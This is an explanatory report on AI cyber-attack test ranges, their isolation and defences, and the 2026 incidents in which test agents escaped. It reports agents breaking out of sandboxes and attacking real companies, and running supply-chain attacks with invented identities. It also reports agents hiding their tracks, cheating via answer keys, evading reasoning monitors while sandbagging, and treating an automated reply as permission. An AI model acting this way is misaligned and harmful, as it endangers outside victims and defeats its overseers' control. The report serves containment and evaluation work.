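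The agents started with a network connection and no passwords, as in The Last Ones, and had to gain administrative control of the research part. In results AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models tested their own hypotheses about the network's defences and built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

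GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to its fastest run.

The strength of the "every completed run" result depends on the number of runs. Five successes in five runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and ten in ten with a rate as low as 72%. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still hard to explain by luck unless there were very few runs.

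AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish them. Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it, from its successors, which always did, but it doesn't measure how large that gap is. It can distinguish between the successors only by time and cost. A later model that also solves every run could be slightly or vastly better than they are at attacking.

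AISI had the same problem with its smaller tasks. By May, Mythos Preview was solving the six longest every time, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the budget that low because, without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate the length of task they can complete.

### Budgets and shortcuts

A low token budget keeps a test informative but makes models look weaker than they are. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. A real attacker would have no reason to stop there if spending a few more dollars might help the attack succeed.

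Time limits have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's median of nearly 43 hours on Zero Energy is more than twenty times AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit. GLM-5.1's runs there averaged 111 minutes, so many of them probably hit the limit, while GPT-5.5's averaged 85 minutes. Part of GPT-5.5's lead may therefore come from faster replies. A failure within a budget shows that the agent couldn't do the task at that price or in that time, but it is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

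Errors in the test can raise scores, because an agent may find a route that the designers didn't intend. On Zero Energy, a router configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, which was meant to be part of the test. They still had to defeat hardened systems to reach the goal. It isn't clear how much longer they would have taken without the error, or whether they would have succeeded as often.

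Other shortcuts are closer to cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a test by the security company Alias Robotics and its partners, an agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the testers could verify only 14 flags as its own work. Internet access makes a range more realistic, but it also lets an agent look up answers. A tester who checks only the flag will count such a run as a success, so someone also has to check how the agent got it.

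Errors can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Eight of ten runs by Opus 4.5 in the same test ended early because connections dropped or tools stopped responding. If a tester counts those runs as ordinary failures, the score mostly measures how reliably the equipment worked.

### What happens when AI defenders join in?

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. On the ranges where Liu and colleagues added defences, agents adapted to antivirus software that deleted their attack files, but they repeatedly triggered decoys and left many warnings in the logs. These tests do not show how much a competent defender would lower the agents' scores.

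Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tried to measure that by running the same attacks with and without AI agents defending the network. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either another copy of it or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. The defender could read logs, change passwords, add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs and cut off machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used three tiers of networks, which they describe as increasingly realistic.

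**Commercial training labs.** The first tier was two networks from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Opus 4.5 captured all five flags on a two-machine network in 77 minutes. Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags on a 15-machine network in about eight hours. The company doesn't let customers install their own defenders, so these results only show what agents can do unopposed.

**An open-source platform.** MHBench has eight scenarios with between 2 and 30 machines, and each run lasted an hour. With no defenders, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag in the four smaller scenarios. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added defenders to two scenarios in three ways: a single agent on one important machine, a separate agent on every machine, or one central agent controlling all the machines.

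**Professional exercises.** The third tier came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises. One scenario was a technology company's network with about 20 machines. The other had about 15 machines and covered a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a full description of the network, the administrators' passwords, and 30 minutes to prepare before the attack.

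| Network | Defender | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| | An agent on every machine, or one central agent | 0 of 6 flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| | An agent on every machine, or one central agent | 0 of 30 flags |
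| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12 h 9 min |
| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None | 16 machines in about 48 h, over several sessions |
| | Opus 4.6 | No machines in 6 h 53 min |
| | alias2-mini | No machines in 4 h 39 min |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The upper figure seems to be the six machines taken from the defended technology company as a share of the eleven taken when nobody defended it. The summary leaves out the weaker set-ups. A single defender on the 30-machine network made little difference, because the attacker went around it to identical, unprotected machines. With alias2-mini defending the technology company, the attacker took as many machines as it did with no defender.

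In the complete defences on the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. On the haulage firm's network, that would keep the attacker away from the customer database, but the drivers and clerks couldn't use it either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags and compromised machines, not whether the network still worked, so a defender could get a perfect score by switching everything off.

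On the technology company's network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords and blocked thousands of attempts to guess them, and the attack took almost three times as long. But the defender had left the monitoring system badly protected. The attacker found one of the new passwords in that system's records and took control of the whole domain. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with roughly two hours for Opus 4.6. It then failed to change any passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine.

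In the healthcare scenario, the Opus 4.6 defender was responsible for much of its success. It strengthened the firewalls before the attack, detected the attacker after 32 minutes, and shut it out 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini got the same result even though it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, because the strong passwords and login limits already on the network kept the attacker out.

The comparison with the undefended network exaggerates the benefit of defence, because the undefended attacker had about 48 hours. In its first session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, it took only three machines. A fair comparison for alias2-mini's success, using runs of similar length, is therefore three machines taken without defence and none with it. Most of the defended results also come from a single run each, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defences vary from run to run and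 need statistical evaluation.

The attacker was also unusually easy to spot. It was instructed to be stealthy, but its scans and password guesses set off 4,157 alerts before the Opus 4.6 defender in the healthcare scenario detected it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that they probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a more careful attacker. Some of them work for the companies that supplied the tools and the professional ranges, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

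They argue that dynamic ranges will resist saturation because better models improve both the attacker and the defender. That seems right, but changing both makes results harder to compare over time. If an attacker takes six machines this year and six next year, both agents may have improved a lot, or neither may have. A tester could make scores comparable by keeping this year's defender for every future attacker, but attackers would eventually beat it every time. A range used to assign models to tiers probably needs to keep its defender fixed between regular replacements.

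### From a range score to a real network

AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. A score of 6 out of 10 is the model's success rate on one network, not the share of companies it could break into.

Zero Energy supports a stronger claim, because nobody had planted the route and the network had many of the protections that a careful company would use. But it also had no security team, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well on nested virtual machines. The network was small, with no real users, old systems or cloud services. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that a network entirely on a company's premises is unusual today. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably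 break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Some of the differences make a range harder than a real target. Haigh also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. A real company might have a server that nobody has updated for years, or an employee who gives away a password. AgentCyberRange leaves out phishing, attacks on cloud accounts and attacks through suppliers, which a criminal could use. AISI called its Zero Energy results a "floor, not a ceiling", since the models worked without human help and might do better with a larger budget or a better control program.

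Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates remained low on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that each require breaking into a system in common use today. The same model failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-5.5 had already completed The Last Ones, so a model generation that can take over a network with planted weaknesses may still struggle with well-maintained software.

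In an earlier test cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a group of agents called ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses on a live university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. Agents also seem to be noisy outside ranges, since the NCSC described the tools attackers were using in November 2026 in much the same way. Range tests have been a fairly good guide to how agents behave, but they are a much poorer guide to how often an attack on a particular company would succeed.

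## How is a range isolated, and can a test do without the internet?

The router error on Zero Energy let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended, which affected only the test. The same kind of error at the outer edge of a range could put an agent in contact with strangers' computers. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on preventing and handling such failures. The guidance is based on the premise that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An operator who accepts this can't rely on any single barrier, because any barrier may contain a mistake.

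### Limiting what an agent can reach

Suppose an operator is preparing to run an offensive agent on the haulage firm's range. The 26 machines and the attacker's machine are virtual and run on a few physical computers, called hosts. A separate machine keeps the logs and the score.

The agencies want the task description to state the scope and any restrictions. Here it would say that the agent may attack only the three segments. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to write and can make a large difference. The other layers are technical and, unlike the instruction, don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

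Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. The attacker's machine needs a connection to the firm's public website and mail server, but not an account on the hosts or a route to the scoring machine. Without this limit, an agent may use access that nobody meant it to have. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages.

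Passwords and access keys on the range should work nowhere else and expire after the run, because a successful agent will steal several of them. If an engineer reuses a real password on the haulage range, the agent may gain access to a real system. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI lists disposable credentials among the parts of an effective sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software.

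NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Like a reset, destroying the machines after each run removes anything the agent left behind, such as a program that starts again later or a note for the next agent. Agents running at the same time should be able to communicate only through intended channels. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July 2026, describes agents reusing accounts that an earlier agent left for them. Single-use machines alone wouldn't have prevented that, because the earlier agent left its messages on the public internet.

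The hosts should hold only the range, so that an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine finds no staff email, other tests or route to the operator's office network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around the company's research systems: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the computer underneath, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

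An agent can also learn about its operator without escaping its sandbox. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out that it was running at AISI, identified one of the people operating it, and determined when some of the institute's research had taken place. Such details can reveal to an agent that it is in a test, and they would help an agent that tried to deceive the staff.

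The agencies prefer to control network access with a strict allowlist, which names the only destinations a machine may reach. This is safer than a list of forbidden sites because any site someone forgets to list stays unreachable, and a reviewer can check the few entries. On the haulage range, the list for the attacker's machine could contain just the website and the mail server. Any traffic that has to leave the range should pass through a monitored gateway, a machine that records each connection and can cut it.

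One outside connection is hard to avoid, because the model usually runs on its developer's servers. If the control program runs on the attacker's machine, that machine needs a route to those servers. The operator can instead run the control program outside the range and pass only commands in and their output back.

### Noticing and stopping an agent that gets out

According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, the guidance covers monitoring the model, the control program, the host computers and the network. On the haulage range, the operator would check the agent's written reasoning, the commands it issues, the programs running on the hosts and the connections through the gateway.

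Offensive tests are unusually hard to monitor because the permitted behaviour looks criminal. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that existing tools flag most of an agent's legitimate attack steps as problems. The incidents in Irregular's own tests occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Suppose a monitor caught 99% of such runs and wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones. In 10,000 runs with one real incident, it would raise about 100 false alarms for one true one.

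Checking where an agent is acting is much easier than judging what it is doing. Guessing a password is part of the test when the target is the haulage firm's file server, but never when the target is outside the range. The agencies also suggest checking location with canaries, which are decoys that reveal an agent out of bounds. For example, the operator might leave a fake administrator password on a host, outside every virtual machine. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so one attempt to log in with it is strong evidence of an escape. An attack on a honeypot inside the range isn't evidence of an escape, because the agent is allowed to attack it.

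Monitors need protection as well. Many are language models that read the agent's transcript, and text in the transcript might mislead them. The measures in the National Law Review's summary include keeping agents away from the logs, testing the monitors by attacking them, and treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, interprets the guidance as cautioning against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this, because there is too much data for people to read.

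That reliance looks risky. Gooding reports on tests in which OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to hide that it was deliberately underperforming. Monitors reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. A model that received no such instruction might be easier to monitor, but an operator would be unwise to depend on that.

When a monitor detects a problem, the guidance calls for automatically shutting down the affected run and pausing similar agents, since other copies of the same model may be doing the same thing. Operators should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On the haulage range, every virtual machine would pause as soon as the gateway stopped sending logs, because an agent that disabled the logging could otherwise continue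 unobserved.

Automatic shutdown works only as well as the monitoring that triggers it. AISI stopped its July test within an hour of the alert, but the out-of-scope activity had begun up to three days earlier. Under the guidance, operators should rebuild from verified copies before a restart and check that the allowlist, the monitors and the shutdown mechanism all work. They can also replay the incident record to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught the activity.

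### How well do the layers hold?

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which paused its most advanced training in September 2026 after a model found a way out of a supposedly offline environment. The company then had teams of agents, running on its most capable models, look for weaknesses in that environment. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines, and a way to communicate through shared hardware. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors.

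Individual layers failed several times, but the combination mostly held, which is the reason for having layers. However, OpenAI was testing its own systems, and its wording does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or easy to notice. The company had also kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions. This is a good reason for the haulage range to keep its logs and scores on local machines instead of sending them to an outside service.

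Testing barriers with a strong agent is risky because the agent may get through. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend it only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. The operator therefore needs some confidence in the outer barriers before letting an agent attack the inner ones.

### The dispute over internet access

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. AISI similarly said it left access open in its July test so that agents could download the tools they needed and work in conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker.

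On the haulage range, for example, a human attacker who didn't recognise the firm's mail program would look it up, read about its known weaknesses and fetch a suitable tool. An agent that can do none of this may fail for a reason that wouldn't stop a criminal. The test would then make the model look safer than it is, and a developer might release it with too few safeguards.

Critics mostly accept that point. Diario TI agrees that a test which blocks every difficult route in advance may underestimate a model, but argues that realism doesn't give testers permission to experiment on other people's infrastructure or contact people who know nothing about the test. This objection doesn't depend on how likely an accident is, because the operator of the haulage range can authorise attacks only on its own 26 machines.

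Others think the risk was so obvious that AISI should not have taken it. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without network sandboxing. With the cyber classifiers also switched off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking organisations to air-gap cyber-capable models by default. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* defines air-gapping as physical or logical isolation from outside networks. The signatories also propose an international body to set standards for containment methods that would later allow more internet access.

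Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the call. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). That may be true of the incidents so far, and Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most cases like its own. But isolation has to withstand engineering failures, and Irregular doubts that existing safeguards will be enough for stronger models.

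*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports another objection, from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He says that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify this. His objection is much weaker for a range, since the haulage network would fit on a few computers in one room and the model could stay where it is.

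By the end of the year, the testers had moved much closer to their critics' position. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also building into its ranges the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already had. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The remaining dispute is about the minority of tests that might still need internet access.

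### Four ways to build the test

An operator has several options between a fully sealed range and an open connection.

| Design | What it can measure | What it misses | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed range | Breaking into the range with the tools supplied | Finding new tools and information; dealings with outsiders | Nobody, unless isolation fails |
| Sealed range with local copies of services | The same, plus finding and using tools and documents | Anything missing from the copies; dealings with outsiders | Nobody, unless isolation fails |
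| Simulated internet | Whether an agent attacks or deceives outsiders | Whether those attacks would work on real targets | Nobody, unless isolation fails |
| Filtered live access | Use of real, current services | Whatever the filter blocks | Owners and users of every permitted service |

A test can measure an agent's ability to attack systems without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran all its evaluations on the Zero Energy range with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. By the Wilson method, these results are compatible with true success rates as low as 76% and 74%, respectively.

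The loss of realism matters mainly when an agent fails. An agent that takes over a sealed range could presumably have done so with internet access too, so isolation doesn't weaken the evidence of its ability. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed every run on Zero Energy partly because a tool or document was missing. A richer environment is therefore more useful to a tester who needs evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous than to one who only needs evidence that it is strong.

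**Local copies.** Much of what agents need from the internet is ordinary software and documentation, which the operator can copy in advance. OpenAI has done this on a large scale with an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages, where models can practise browsing and searching. On the haulage range, a much smaller collection of security tools and manuals might be enough. The tester could also leave out published solutions, which some agents have looked up during tests.

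The operator has to fill the copy with files before the run and then disconnect it. A service that fetches missing files on demand is still connected to the internet, and an agent may find a flaw in it. OpenAI's agents exploited such a flaw in a service that stored software packages before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A sealed range can record an agent's attempts to contact the outside world, but the attempts fail, so the tester never learns what the agent would have done next. A simulated internet of websites and people lets the agent continue, and the tester can observe how it treats those sites and people.

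AISI used this approach to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off and no access to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. A supply chain attack hides malicious code in software that the real target uses, so that the target installs it. Without being asked, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol also did so unasked, in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

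GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator could easily prevent this by making the automated reply a refusal. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

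Gooding describes a separate version of the test, from the report OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, in which other language models made up the result of every command. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, GPT-6 Astra attempted out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but they didn't prevent every attempt.

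These results are good evidence that a simulated internet can reveal conduct that would be dangerous on a real one. The exact rates are less reliable, because the software playing the developers decides whether they fall for the deception. A completed attack is therefore better evidence of the agent's conduct than of its skill. The ranking of the models also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own figures, which Gooding quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

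AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it noticed that its surroundings were fake. In separate tests by the firm Apollo Research, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Awareness could distort the results in either direction, since a model might behave better if it suspects a test or attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

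The second possibility is still worrying, because a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake can mistake a real target for a fake one. AISI warned that other models had declared real environments to be simulated before taking unauthorised actions in them. AISI also concedes that information from past incidents helps testers look for known failures, but that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem.

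**Filtered live access.** An allowlist limits which sites an agent can reach, but not what it does on them. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, would be a natural entry because agents download tools from it, but it is also where an agent in AISI's July test tried to get malicious code into a real project. A filter would have to distinguish downloading a file from posting a message, even while a capable agent looked for the filter's mistakes.

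Diario TI recommends allowing live internet access only in exceptional cases, after tests on simulated networks, and then only with decoy data and an explicit list of authorised destinations. It also calls for human approval of any action that changes something, monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect, and someone other than the test's designers with the authority to stop the test.

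Those conditions would be difficult to meet in routine testing. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, so people couldn't approve every outside action. They could do so for a few closely watched runs that use accounts the tester owns and websites whose owners have agreed to take part.

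## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

AISI opened its connection on purpose, but most of the cyber tests that went wrong in 2026 were meant to be offline. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to an executive of the security company Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half reached an outsider. The executive thinks the true number is over 80, based on a personal tally.

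The cyber tests failed in four ways: an accidental connection, a deliberate connection with unclear limits, a barrier that agents broke through, and an allowlist that was too broad. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that confusing one type of failure with another could lead organisations to the wrong fix, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

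### A range connected to the internet by mistake

In Irregular's tests, models had to attack fictional companies in a simulated environment. Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was due to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither knew about the connection until July.

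In one scenario, Irregular had also given the fictional target a name that matched a real domain. If the haulage range's invented firm were accidentally named after a real haulier, an agent that couldn't reach the invented firm's systems might find the real company's website and attack that.

Models from four developers broke into real systems during Irregular's tests.

| Developer and model | What happened outside the range | Did the model stop when it had evidence that the target was real? |
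|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Stole a company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data, over four runs | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | No |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes |
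| OpenAI, model not named | Broke into a website with the fictional target's name | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a weakness at one company | Not disclosed |
| Google, Gemini | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or publicly posted credentials | Yes, according to Google |

Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 case the most serious. Mythos 5's package was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Mythos 5 had not targeted that company and had no information about it.

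OpenAI (2026) said in a statement of 4 August that Irregular had found no effect beyond the affected website's own data. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed the break-in but hasn't confirmed a report by The Information that Muse Spark 1.1 also altered the company's internal environment.

Nobody seems to have caught these break-ins as they happened. Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which happened in April. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

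The review also missed a set of runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had hacked external systems in January, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The company had taken about seven months to discover the hacking.

Google's case dates from May. Irregular told Google about it at the end of July, and Google made sure the three companies knew. Google didn't tell the public, on the grounds that the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the case in September. The Irish Times also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI says the two are separate, and the Hugging Face agents came from OpenAI's internal tests.

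Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching name. It also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

### Live access with unclear limits

AISI's July test compared two ranges in a total of 122 runs with seven models. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend, needed to be told this.

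AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

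The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside services. It also put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could reach, but there is no evidence that any real system fetched it.

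AISI noticed the activity because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

Part of the cause was mistakes in the task instructions, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going out of scope. But some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, checking that tasks are solvable, and auditing its past tests.

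Some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because AISI sells no models and published a detailed account of its own mistakes.

### A barrier that the agents defeated

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access or to communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this.

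The agents were trying to cheat. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, but some had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept looking for the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

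The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data wasn't affected.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw that an agent had internet access it wasn't allowed, but the people who later handled the problem didn't know how significant this was. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

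Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and on 20 July the company linked it to the attack. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't monitoring these tests that way. It has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the July version might not have done as well.

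METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents took part in a coordinated attack and often tried to cover their tracks, CNA reports. The account of the missed warnings in May, and of the agents' last six days inside OpenAI's network, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

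In response, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### An allowlist that was too broad

The US testing firm Frontier Security ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark that uses AISI's software. The allowlist blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable so that the test machine could maintain its software packages. The benchmark's files were also on GitHub. Kimi K3 downloaded them and read the answer key instead of solving the task, according to ComplexDiscovery.

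Frontier clarified on 8 August that the model never had unrestricted internet access. No outsider seems to have been harmed, but a tester who looked only at the score would have overestimated the model's skill. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it. That may be true, but the tester could also have prevented the model from accessing the answers.

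### How often does this happen?

Anthropic found 6 breaches in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The two rates measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, even if it failed. The most serious attempts in AISI's test failed, so Anthropic's stricter definition might have excluded most or all of AISI's 10 runs.

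The agents' opportunities also differed. AISI gave every agent internet access and expected the agents to use it. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, and its total covers all runs in which Claude could have obtained it, though in many of them Claude may never have tried. AISI was also testing recent models on hard tasks, some of which had faulty instructions. Anthropic compiled its figures before it discovered the runs it had missed.

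Anthropic's rate can still be used to roughly estimate the chance of a breach across many runs. If each run has an independent chance *p* of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 6 in 141,006 and *n* at 10,000, this is about 35%. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so 10,000 isn't extreme. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six breaches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 60%.

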